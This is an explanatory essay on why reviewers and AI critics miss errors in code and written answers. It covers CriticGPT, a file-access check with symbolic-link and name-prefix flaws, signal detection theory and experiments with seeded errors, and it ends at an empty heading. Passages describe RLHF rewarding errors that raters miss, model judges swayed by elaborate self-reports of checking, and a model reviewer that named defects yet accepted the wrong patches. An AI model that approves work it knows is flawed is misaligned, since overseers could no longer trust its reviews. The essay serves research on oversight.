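# How experiments establish why an evaluator missed an error

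## What it means to say why an error was missed

Evaluators judge whether a piece of work contains errors. Examples include a programmer who reviews a colleague's change before it goes into a product and a contractor whom an AI company pays to grade a chatbot's answers. Both let errors through. A *miss* is an error that was present but that the evaluator did not report, and a *false alarm* is a reported error that was not there. Anyone who knows where the errors are can count the misses. It is harder to say why an evaluator missed a particular error, because the error is absent from the report whether the evaluator lacked a fact, had the fact but did not work out its consequence, or never read the line.

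The reasons an evaluator missed an error matter to AI developers. Many of them train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so training can reward an error that the raters miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than paid contractors who reviewed the same code. One of the paper's examples contains two flaws in a single line, and people can miss each for a different reason.

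### The file-access check

The task asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) devised the task for a study of programmers, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reproduces ChatGPT's solution. The code turns the path into an absolute one, a full address from the top of the file system, and refuses to open the file unless that address starts with the text "/safedir".

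The address "/safedir_private/salaries.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would return a file from a different directory. A reader who knows that the test compares text character by character can work this out from the code alone.

Symbolic links can also get past the check. A symbolic link is an entry in a file system that looks like an ordinary file or folder but redirects the operating system to another location. If "/safedir/report" is a link to a password file in another directory, its address passes the check and the system opens the password file. The code contains no reference to links, so to see the flaw the reader has to know that they exist and that the Python function used here to make the path absolute only tidies the text of the address and does not follow links.

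CriticGPT's comment named both flaws and suggested comparing the paths with another Python function, commonpath, or "a more robust method". Using commonpath without changing the rest of the code would fix only the problem of similar names, because the path it receives would still not show where a link leads. An evaluator needs to know this to check the critique, just as they would to check the code.

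Both flaws have occurred in working software. In July 2025 the vulnerability database OSV published two advisories on a server that gives AI systems access to files. The server is one of the reference programs for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes access to unintended files whose paths start with the path of an allowed directory, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access through symbolic links inside allowed directories.

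### The steps from an error to a report

To report the link flaw, an evaluator has to get through five steps:

1. Reach the passage, here the line with the "/safedir" test.
2. Look for that kind of fault. An evaluator who asks only whether the function opens the right file will not ask how an intruder might get round the test.
3. Have the needed fact, that links exist and that this code does not follow them.
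4. Draw the inference that a link inside "/safedir" will pass the test and lead out of the directory.
5. Judge the fault worth reporting, which means being sure enough of it and thinking it serious enough to write down.

Observations of working programmers support most of these steps. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers, most of them recommended by colleagues or companies as especially good, carry out 25 reviews from their own queues. Some reviews were complete, but in others the reviewer read only part of the change, attended to one aspect of it, or settled for a superficial understanding and trusted the automated tests. Reviewers who don't reach a passage have thus often chosen to spend their effort elsewhere, which is sensible if someone else is covering the rest. The reviewers also knew of common problems and could look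 for them directly in the code. This ties the second step closely to the third, because people look for the faults they have met before.

The fifth step is easy to forget. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) asked ten developers to think aloud through 34 reviews and found that they often deliberated over whether to write a comment at all. One developer suspected a misplaced database connection, acknowledged that the project might do the same elsewhere, and decided to comment anyway. Another reviewer with the same suspicion might not have commented. The file-access code contains a small flaw that could be missed in this way. It refuses access by raising FileAccessError, which is not built into Python and is not defined in the lines that OpenAI printed. A forbidden path would therefore trigger a different error from the one intended, but the file would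 stay closed. Plenty of competent reviewers would notice this and not report it.

Heander and colleagues also found that reviewers loop between understanding the code, assessing it and choosing what to do next. The five steps are listed in order of dependence (the inference requires the fact), which may not be the order in which a reviewer thinks.

For decades, radiologists have classified misses by the step that failed. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes the scheme of Kundel and colleagues, who recorded where clinicians looked while they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In a search error, the clinician never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it for longer but still does not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*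 reports that about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

The proportions differ when errors are classified without gaze records. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist did not identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect, and only 20–40% to misinterpretation. Different images and readers may explain part of the gap. But if a radiologist looked at a nodule for a full second and left it out of the report, someone with the gaze record would call this a decision error, while someone with only the report would probably call it a perceptual error. Because the label depends on which records are available, it is a weak basis for choosing a remedy.

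### Defining a cause by the change that would have led to detection

The reason an evaluator missed an error is better defined as what would have had to be different for the same evaluator to find it in the same piece of work.

An evaluator misses an error through *missing knowledge* when they lack a fact needed to see it. For example, an evaluator who overlooks a flaw in how code handles symbolic links would find it if told how symbolic links work and that the code does not follow them, with nothing else changed.

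A miss is due to *limited reasoning* when the evaluator had the facts and examined the passage but did not draw the inference that exposes the error. More facts would not help this evaluator, but part of the reasoning would, such as the question of what the test returns for a directory called "/safedir_private".

A miss is due to *inattention* if the evaluator could have found the error but did not examine the passage or did not look for that kind of error. A request to reread the line, or to look for security holes, would have led the evaluator to find the error without telling them anything they did not already know.

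To show why an evaluator missed an error, an experiment has to find the smallest change that lets the evaluator catch it. A full explanation would fix any kind of miss, so it can't identify the cause. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the critic had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the critic had selected the cases behind the 24%. Even at face value, the comparison cannot show why the first contractors missed the problems, because a critique supplies the location, the relevant fact, the inference and a nudge to report the problem all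 at once.

Under this definition, the cause is a property of each miss rather than of the error. A security engineer who overlooks the link flaw late on a Friday has the knowledge to catch it, though most people who overlook it probably don't. Anyone can skim past either flaw in the file-access check. Experimenters can plant an error that takes a particular fact to detect, but they cannot control why a given person fails to report it.

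The definitions also distinguish never having learned a fact from knowing it but failing to recall it. The Moses illusion is a well-known demonstration of failed recall. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts experiments in which Erickson and Mattson told participants beforehand that some questions might be distorted. Participants still gave the "Moses" answer 52.3% of the time, even though they knew enough to notice the error. In a further study, the experimenters moved the name to the start of a sentence and asked participants to judge whether the sentence was true or false, and the figure fell to 26.5%. Because they changed the position and the format together, the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. It also can't be explained by new knowledge,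 since neither change taught participants who built the Ark.

An evaluator may be able to explain symbolic links yet not think of them while reviewing code. If a bare reminder ("consider links") is enough for the evaluator to find the error, the miss counts as inattention, because the evaluator was not looking for that kind of fault. The boundary is not sharp, since the reminder also tells a complete novice that links are relevant. But the novice can't use that information until someone explains what links are.

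### The same causes in a written answer

Code is a convenient example because someone can run it, but long written answers raise the same problem. The following passage is invented, including its trial figures, and contains three errors.

> Your doctor has prescribed simvastatin to lower your cholesterol. Take one tablet every evening. You can keep drinking grapefruit juice at breakfast, because the drink and the tablet will be many hours apart. In the trial you mention, 4% of patients on the dummy pill had a heart attack, against 3% of those on the drug, so the drug prevents a heart attack in one of every four people who take it. Your doctor may order a blood test after a few weeks. If you get muscle pain, call the surgery before you take your next morning tablet.

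To see that the grapefruit advice is wrong, an evaluator has to know that the juice raises the amount of simvastatin in the blood, and that this effect lasts long enough that taking the two some hours apart is still not safe. Rereading the text carefully won't supply that knowledge. The error in the trial sentence can be found from the sentence itself. Heart attacks fell from four per hundred patients to three, so the drug spared one person in a hundred, and "one in four" is the share of heart attacks prevented. The phrase "morning tablet" contradicts the second sentence, and anyone who notices both will see the error.

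These are the most likely causes for an ordinary reader. A pharmacist who approves the grapefruit line already knew the relevant fact, and someone who hurries through the trial sentence may never have reached the arithmetic. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) shows how hard it is to identify the cause from the outside. In that study, human evaluators of language-model answers relied on skimming and keyword matching and had difficulty detecting logical contradictions. They may have missed the contradictions because they skimmed, or they may have read both halves and failed to connect them.

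### Sensitivity and the reporting threshold

An evaluator can also complete the first four steps but not the last. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, accounts for this by splitting performance into two quantities. It assumes that every item, flawed or clean, gives the evaluator some impression of wrongness. The strength of this impression varies from item to item along a bell curve, and the curve for flawed items is centred on a stronger impression than the curve for clean ones. In the basic model, both curves have the same width. *Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *reporting threshold* is how strong the impression must be before the evaluator reports an error.

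Two observed rates are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags and F the share of clean items. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, below which a proportion p of the curve lies. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A higher c means a more reluctant evaluator. Here are two made-up evaluators:

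| | Reluctant | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged (H) | 30% | 60% |
| Clean items flagged (F) | 5% | 20% |
| z(H) | −0.52 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Threshold c | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| Flawed items missed | 70% | 40% |

The reluctant and ready evaluators tell flawed work from clean about equally well, but the reluctant one misses far more errors. The threshold can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β, as in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Under the equal-width model, β equals e raised to the power d' × c. The reluctant evaluator reports an error only when an impression is at least about 3.4 times as likely to come from flawed work as from clean, while the ready evaluator does so at about 1.4 times.

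Suppose the reluctant evaluator accepted false alarms on 20% of clean items. If its sensitivity stayed the same, the model predicts that it would catch about 61% of flawed items. That would remove about 31 of the 70 misses in every 100 flawed items, without giving the evaluator a new fact, a better argument or a second reading. Reluctance to report is therefore a fourth cause, by the same test that defined the other causes.

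However, these two rates alone do not prove reluctance. Someone who reads only half of the items, flags 60% of the flawed and 10% of the clean ones in that half, and passes the rest without reading them would have overall rates of 30% and 5%. These rates match the reluctant evaluator's, but the cause is inattention. To tell the two people apart, experimenters need more evidence, such as confidence ratings on every item or results under an instruction that changes how readily people report errors.

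An evaluator's threshold for rejecting work can change while its ability to find errors stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations that either met a user's criteria or broke one of them. The models always saw the customer review that exposed the violation, and the study varied how elaborately each recommendation described its own checking. The models rejected at least 99% of flawed recommendations throughout, but as the description grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to rejecting 96%. Because the models already caught nearly every flaw, the study could hardly have detected a gain in sensitivity, and the errors in the recommendations were not hidden. It does show why a count of caught errors is a poor summary of an evaluator. *Same Performance, Hidden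 Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies of people who make decisions with AI assistance, because measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI do not reveal whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand.

A high threshold for reporting errors is sometimes the right choice, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI's alignment blog describes an automated code reviewer for which the company accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning fewer real bugs caught, in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI reasoned that a finding should be worth more, in expectation, than the human time spent checking it and the damage a false alarm does.

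### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Each cause of a missed error needs a different remedy. Reference material helps an evaluator who lacks a fact, worked-through reasoning helps one who cannot connect the facts, and a checklist or a more careful reading helps one who was not looking. An evaluator who is reluctant to report errors needs different instructions or a smaller penalty for being wrong. A remedy for the wrong cause costs money and may do harm. For example, evaluators who do not know about symbolic links will mostly produce false alarms if they are told to report more.

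McAleese and colleagues attributed their contractors' catching fewer bugs than the models to shorter reviews, missing domain knowledge and sheer difficulty, in that order of importance. This is an informed impression from reading the contractors' critiques, not an experimental result. A short review may come from someone who stopped reading or from someone who noticed more than they wrote down. The contractors' critiques also contained far fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than the models' did, which fits a stricter threshold for reporting. More paid time would help reviewers who stopped reading but do little for those who left out problems they had noticed.

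Access to references doesn't always make up for missing knowledge either. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per example, yet some plainly lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries. Someone who has never heard of symbolic links has no reason to look them up. A study by Perry and colleagues supports this, though its programmers were writing the file-access function rather than reviewing it. Those who wrote a secure version tended either to know already that a path must be resolved to its true location or to come across this while searching the web. Only 12% of participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure version, compared with 29% of those without one. The groups were small, and each percentage represents four people. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with the assistant may have been less likely to search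 the web.

In some tasks, a lack of facts or time does not seem to explain the errors. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered questions about which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which others, and averaged 29% correct. A technical background, more education and familiarity with such texts made no difference, and longer deliberation brought no meaningful improvement. A developer who responded with a training course or another hour per text would be addressing a cause that the data do not show.

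## Planting errors whose nature is known

When a chatbot makes a mistake by accident, nobody has a list of the facts and inferences a reader needs to notice it. Experimenters can make such a list if they write the mistakes into the material themselves. Because they know where each *seeded error* is and what is wrong there, they can count misses without relying on a second reviewer, who may overlook the same errors. A careful procedure can also rule out some explanations for a miss.

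### Choosing the errors and writing them in

Experimenters usually take sound material and change a small part of it. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues used six small projects, each in Java and Python versions. Two of the researchers and an outside professional checked the programs, and the team then added 48 issues to them. An earlier study had found that about three quarters of the problems reviewers raise concern how easy the code is to maintain, and a quarter concern what it does. To keep the mix realistic, the team followed that finding, so most of the planted issues were things like duplicated code and misleading comments.

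These choices determine which causes a study can detect. The team picked programs that any seasoned developer could follow, so missing knowledge is an unlikely reason for a miss. The reporting threshold is a more likely reason for missing the many maintenance issues, because a reviewer can notice duplicated code and decide that it isn't worth a comment.

A language model can plant errors in written answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes four kinds of planted error, among them swapped names, inverted causes and crucial omissions. The instructions for swapping names also require the model to log exactly what it changed and rate how hard a general reader would find the error to spot. The log is useful, but the rating is only the model's guess.

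### Checking that the errors are neither obvious nor impossible

An error that everyone finds, or that nobody finds, is no use for comparing evaluators or kinds of help. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that make a program crash, since a developer would rarely submit one for review. Trying the errors on a few people first is a better way to check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to find.

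Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, did this with the specification of a fictional wellness platform for employees. It contained three seeded errors:

- a demand for instant processing in the same paragraph as a queue that the system empties once a day
- a database query built directly from whatever the user types, which lets an attacker insert commands
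- detailed monitoring of staff, with the setting to refuse it buried several menus deep

All three people in the pretest, a programmer and two clinical psychologists, objected to the monitoring. Only the programmer flagged the query. Nobody spelled out the contradiction, although the programmer got partial credit for raising a concern about the same part of the system. Three people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their results suggest that how hard an error is to find depends on the reader.

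In Fukui's main experiment, teams of language models found at least one of the errors in every run under every condition. Because the score was always at its maximum, the experiment could not show whether the different team structures harmed error detection. Experimenters therefore need to pretest planted errors on evaluators like the ones they mean to study.

### Control errors, clean items and a hidden purpose

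A *control error* is a second, easier seeded error that shows whether the evaluator was making an effort. In the answer about simvastatin, the reference to a "morning tablet" could serve as the control, because spotting it takes no medical knowledge. An evaluator who catches it but accepts the grapefruit advice was probably reading with some care. If the evaluator misses both, the experimenter has no grounds for attributing the grapefruit miss to a lack of pharmacological knowledge.

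This evidence is weaker than it looks. Attention varies within a text, so care in the last sentence doesn't prove care in the fourth. Someone may also notice "morning" but think it too minor to report. A good control error is therefore close to the error it accompanies and about as serious.

Experimenters also include *clean items*, material without known errors, to measure false alarms. It is hard to be sure that an item is clean. In a test described in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), language models reviewed scientific code, including some with planted defects and 69 changes with none. Depending on the model, the reviewers rejected 0 to 40 of those 69, and most of their objections named real weaknesses. Similarly, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that most false alarms by model reviewers concerned behaviour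 that the official fix shared. Some false alarms therefore occur because the reviewer is stricter than whoever wrote the answer key.

Long answers pose the same problem. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected annotations of medical answers from chatbots and found that first-pass annotators frequently missed factual errors that later checkers confirmed. A language model helped by suggesting further possible errors, but it missed some that the annotators had caught. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is free of errors, and experimenters do better to have someone examine every apparent false alarm before they count it.

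Evaluators who know that a text contains planted errors will search it differently from a text they read at work. Fukui told pretest participants only that the document was a specification and asked them to identify any problems. The share of flawed items matters too, because evaluators who find an error in every item will soon expect one. When the material gives medical advice, the experimenters have to correct the planted errors afterwards, or participants may go on believing, for example, that grapefruit juice is safe.

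### Scoring the reports

A reviewer can flag the right line for the wrong reason. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that uses the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. In all five runs, a model reviewer questioned whether the function's input was sorted and then declared the code correct. A scorer who checked only whether the review had criticized the function would have recorded five detections.

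An evaluator can find an error and still accept the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports that Anthropic's Haiku model, at one setting, accepted 28 wrong patches (proposed changes to a program) and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour the patch got wrong. By the definitions used for people, those 16 cases look more like a high threshold for rejecting than a failure to see the error, so a scorer should record the error's reported location, the stated reason and the verdict separately.

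Human scorers can apply such rules consistently if they know what to look for. Two members of Tufano's team read all 72 reviews independently and disagreed on only three, over the number of issues reported or the number of seeded issues found. Fukui scored the model teams by matching keywords, which takes less work but can give credit for a word used in another context.

### The OpenAI inserted-bug study

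McAleese and colleagues used this procedure on real ChatGPT answers. They selected answers that were mostly Python code and paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into them. After inserting each bug, the contractor explained it in writing, as if they had just caught it in someone else's code.

OpenAI also asked the contractors to verify that a language-model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The company didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. To check for obvious traces of editing, the researchers trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the smaller models struggled to do so.

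Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without help. They came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could decline an item but did so only 4% of the time, typically because it was not in English or was broken. Few, if any, seem to have declined because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They read the original explanation of the bug and rated on a seven-point scale whether each critique had pointed it out. No contractor rated their own critique. The contractors agreed more on this question than on whether a critique was complete or contained trivial complaints, which is one of the main benefits of planting bugs. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

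McAleese and colleagues also used a set of naturally occurring bugs, taken from answers that an earlier contractor had rated poorly while pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but this does not show that they are harder to spot than natural bugs in general. The natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out any that nobody had noticed, while the contractors had tried to discard inserted bugs that the critic always found.

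McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a limitation. CriticGPT, trained largely on inserted bugs, learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among those bugs. The researchers also tried pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems. One solution in each pair passed the tests and the other failed, so the second was certain to contain a natural error. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and did worse as the problems got harder. A failed test proves that a program is wrong but does not identify the fact or inference that would expose the mistake.

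OpenAI did not test the study's ranking of causes (short reviews, missing domain knowledge and difficult tasks). It could have done so by giving some reviewers more time, a guide to the relevant library or an easier bug, and measuring how many misses each change prevented. The categories also overlap. Missing knowledge can produce a short review, because a reviewer who has never used a library has little to write about it. A bug may be difficult because it requires a rare fact, a long chain of reasoning or close attention to a dull passage, so difficulty is not a separate cause.

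People tend to plant bugs in code they understand well, so the person who inserts a bug may also know something the reviewer doesn't. The written explanations could help show how often this happened. Anyone with access to them could sort the bugs by the knowledge they require and compare detection rates.

### Detection rates in other experiments

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, people who reviewed the code unaided found a median of 50% of the seeded issues. Those who started from a ChatGPT review also reported a median of 50%, although that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. They seem to have searched little beyond the issues it listed.

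In a further condition, the researchers wrote reviews that named every seeded issue, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and presented them as automatically generated. Participants kept nearly all of these comments but only about seven in nine of those that ChatGPT had written itself, so they were not accepting everything attributed to an AI. This suggests that they considered the seeded issues worth reporting once someone pointed them out. It is therefore less likely that unaided reviewers noticed the half they missed and chose not to report it, though some participants may simply have deferred to a convincing comment.

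That study did not use AI-written programs. Few human detection rates for AI output are available from 2025 and 2026, and some come from people who were using the code rather than reviewing it. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 participants missed both security flaws planted in code from a chatbot. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) mentions an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure. Warnings did not overcome their over-reliance on its advice. These results are not detection rates for reviewers, because people who want a working program may never try to check the advice.

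Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came closer to ordinary code review. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review code with planted faults, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. But they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not score whether participants found the faults.

In the astrophysics test, the models acting as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, or 66% to 98%. The three GPT models caught the most and also rejected the most clean changes.

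### Sorting and matching the seeds

A single detection rate for a mixed set of errors gives little information about why an evaluator missed some of them. Experimenters can improve the design by classifying the errors before the review, recording the facts and inference needed to detect each one and the passages the evaluator must read. Two people can classify the errors independently, then discuss any disagreements.

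Even carefully sorted errors can end up in the wrong category. *The Specification as Quality Gate* gave a model reviewer five functions with ordinary bugs, and the reviewer found all of them in every run. The paper then used five functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although reaching either limit should have been enough. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%. The bug in a flat-rate tax calculation turned out to be detectable from the pattern of the arithmetic, so a reviewer could find it without knowing the convention.

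The sorted groups also have to be alike in other ways. If the errors that require special knowledge are in longer passages, reviewers may miss them because they are tired. Errors near the end of a file may get less attention, and minor errors may go unreported. Severity is hard to match using one person's opinion. Two outside developers rated issues from Tufano's study on a scale of one to three. The seeded issues averaged 2.2 and the other issues that unaided reviewers had found averaged 1.8, but the raters' agreement beyond chance was only modest.

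The closest match comes from putting different errors in the same place. A small edit can remove either flaw in the file-access check. Replacing Python's function abspath with realpath, which follows symbolic links, removes the link flaw. Adding a slash to "/safedir" stops the check from accepting a directory with a similar name. If "/safedir" is itself an ordinary directory, this gives four versions:

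| Version | Function that prepares the address | Required beginning | Files wrongly opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name flaw only | realpath | /safedir | Those in directories such as /safedir_private |
| Link flaw only | abspath | /safedir/ | Those that a link inside /safedir leads to |
| Both flaws | abspath | /safedir | Both kinds |
| Neither flaw | realpath | /safedir/ | None of these |

The experimenters give each evaluator one randomly chosen version. The versions differ by a few characters in the same short function, and both flaws can expose a private file. The version with neither flaw serves as the clean item. But a security specialist could still object that the program checks the address a moment before it opens the file, so somebody who can write to the directory might swap in a link between the two steps.

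### From the type of error to the cause of the miss

Suppose 48% of evaluators catch the name flaw when it is the only flaw in the version they see, and 24% catch the link flaw in the matching version. This difference would not necessarily mean that half of the evaluators know too little about symbolic links.

That would be right if 60% of evaluators examined the check with security in mind, 80% of those who had the necessary facts reported the flaw, and only half knew how links work. The expected rates would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% for the name flaw and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% for the link flaw. But the rate for the link flaw would also be 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% if everyone knew about links and only 30% thought of them while reviewing. A lesson on links would help in the first case, and a checklist would help in the second. Matching the planted flaws for length, position and severity cannot separate these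 explanations, because people's habits of looking differ between the two types of flaw.

Evaluators can also fail to report the name flaw for several reasons. Some may wrongly believe that Python's text comparison recognizes directory boundaries. Others may never think of a directory with a similar name, or may skim the line. An evaluator may even notice the flaw but not mention it, assuming that the server has no such directory.

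The type of error can still make some explanations for a miss more likely. If the flaws were sorted correctly, a person who misses the link flaw is more likely to lack a fact than a person who misses the name flaw. This supports a claim about groups, but classifying one person's miss requires evidence about that person.

### Defects that real reviewers missed

Researchers know the nature of the errors they plant, but those errors may not resemble the ones reviewers miss at work. Researchers can study the missed errors by looking back through a project's records. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, did this for Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. They used a case-control design, which starts from an outcome and compares the groups that did and did not have it.

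To find security defects that reviewers had caught, they searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words and read the promising ones, which left 516 reviews. To find those that reviewers had missed, they started from 239 security defects in the project's bug tracker. They traced each repair back to the changes that had introduced the defect, and so found 374 reviews that had let one through. The counts differed greatly by type:

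| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Faulty validation of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues observe that reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines and to miss those that required running the code or understanding much more of it. This fits the idea that different types of defect make different demands on reviewers, but the counts are not detection rates, because the proportions depend on how the researchers gathered the caught and missed defects. Their search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which made it easy to find reviews that had caught them. A dangerous function that never led to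 a security report would not appear among the misses. Input validation is a more promising lead, and experimenters have since tested it directly by giving reviewers hints.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review predicted whether it caught the defect. The strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched, and reviewers missed more defects when a change touched more directories. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect. But review time was measured from the start of the review to its end, so finding a flaw may have made a review longer because the author had to fix it.

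People who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may grow less cautious or have less time for each review, or that spotting security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. The data fit all three explanations, though the first two amount to inattention and the third to missing knowledge.

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues found the opposite association at Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, they examined 28,127 reviews of changes made in 2013 and concluded that 54% had missed a bug. They identified the misses with the SZZ algorithm, which finds the lines that each later repair removed or replaced and attributes the bug to the last change to those lines. More experienced reviewers missed fewer bugs, and reviewers with more requests waiting missed more.

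The 54% is probably too high in one respect, because Mozilla's tracker did not distinguish bugs from requests for new features, so the researchers treated every later change as a repair. In a manual check of 100 repairs, 9% of the changes that SZZ blamed were false positives, involving only formatting, comments or empty lines. The figure is probably too low in another respect, because SZZ ignores added lines and so misses any omission that someone repaired only by adding a check. Paul and colleagues used a modified version that blames the lines around an addition.

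The Mozilla models accounted for only 12% to 17% of the variation between reviews that did and did not miss a bug. The two studies may disagree about experience because the Chromium OS model did not measure how many requests a reviewer had waiting, so the number of past reviews may partly have reflected workload. Neither project assigned reviews at random, which could also distort both results. At Mozilla, reviewers who felt unable to give an expert opinion could pass a change to someone better qualified, so the most experienced people may have received the hardest changes. Neither study tested whether a reviewer knew the fact that would have exposed the defect.

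## Testing what the evaluator already knew

Experimenters can find out whether an evaluator lacked a fact by asking about it separately from the review. For each seeded error, they write a question about the fact that exposes it and ask every participant. They then sort the misses by whether the person who missed the error answered its question correctly.

Such a question would help explain why only 24% of evaluators caught the link flaw in the earlier example. Suppose 100 evaluators take a test that perfectly measures whether they know about links. If half of them know, 26 of the 76 who missed the flaw will pass. If everyone knows but few think of links while reviewing, all 76 will pass.

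Evaluators who fail the test might still miss the error after learning the missing fact. If 50 of 100 people know about links, then under the earlier assumptions, a lesson on links would lead only 24 of the other 50 to report the flaw. The remaining 26 would still miss it, most of them because they were not looking for security holes.

The test can also show that the experimenters were wrong to think evaluators needed a particular fact to find an error. If many evaluators fail the question about that fact but still report the error, people can evidently find it without knowing the fact. For example, a model reviewer recognized the tax bug from the pattern of the arithmetic.

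### Choosing the question

General experience is a poor substitute for a test of the particular fact. More experience predicted more misses in one of two projects, Chromium OS and Mozilla, and fewer in the other. Some of OpenAI's experienced contractors did not know particular Python libraries, though they would probably have passed a general Python quiz. Testing the knowledge needed to catch the link flaw takes two questions, because someone who knows what a link is may wrongly believe that Python's abspath function follows it.

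The format of the question also affects the result. In free recall, people answer in their own words ("What does abspath do with a symbolic link?"). In recognition, they pick an answer from a list or say whether a statement is true. Recognition is easier because the list or statement can remind people of a fact they would not have recalled on their own.

The better question format depends on how much the flawed material itself prompts the reader. The bad advice about simvastatin names both the drug and grapefruit juice, so an evaluator who would recognize the pair as dangerous needs no further prompting. The file-access code never mentions links, so an evaluator who picks the right option in a question about links may not think of them while reading the code. An open question such as "How could a file outside the directory pass this check?" removes the prompt but nearly repeats the review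 task. It therefore measures whether people can find the error, which the experimenters already know.

Recognition tests also let people pass by luck. Let k be the share of people who know the fact, and g the chance that someone who doesn't know it picks the right answer. The share who answer correctly, c, consists of everyone who knows plus the lucky guessers:

c = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

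k = (c − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 60 evaluators missed an error and 45 of them answer a four-option question about the relevant fact correctly. The share who answered correctly, c, is 0.75, and the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25. The estimated share who knew the fact, k, is (c − g)/(1 − g) = 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. About 40 of the 60 knew the fact, and about 5 of the other 20 guessed correctly. With so few people, the margin of error from chance alone is about 15 percentage points either way.

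The correction depends on an accurate value of g, the chance that someone who doesn't know the fact answers correctly. If two of the four options are obviously wrong, people who don't know the fact will be right half the time, and the estimate of how many knew it falls to 30. If a popular misconception draws nearly all of them to one wrong option, g is close to zero and almost all 45 knew. The formula also doesn't identify which five people guessed correctly. A second, independent question on the same fact makes it easier to tell who knew it, because a guesser gets both right only one time in sixteen.

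### The Erasmus experiment

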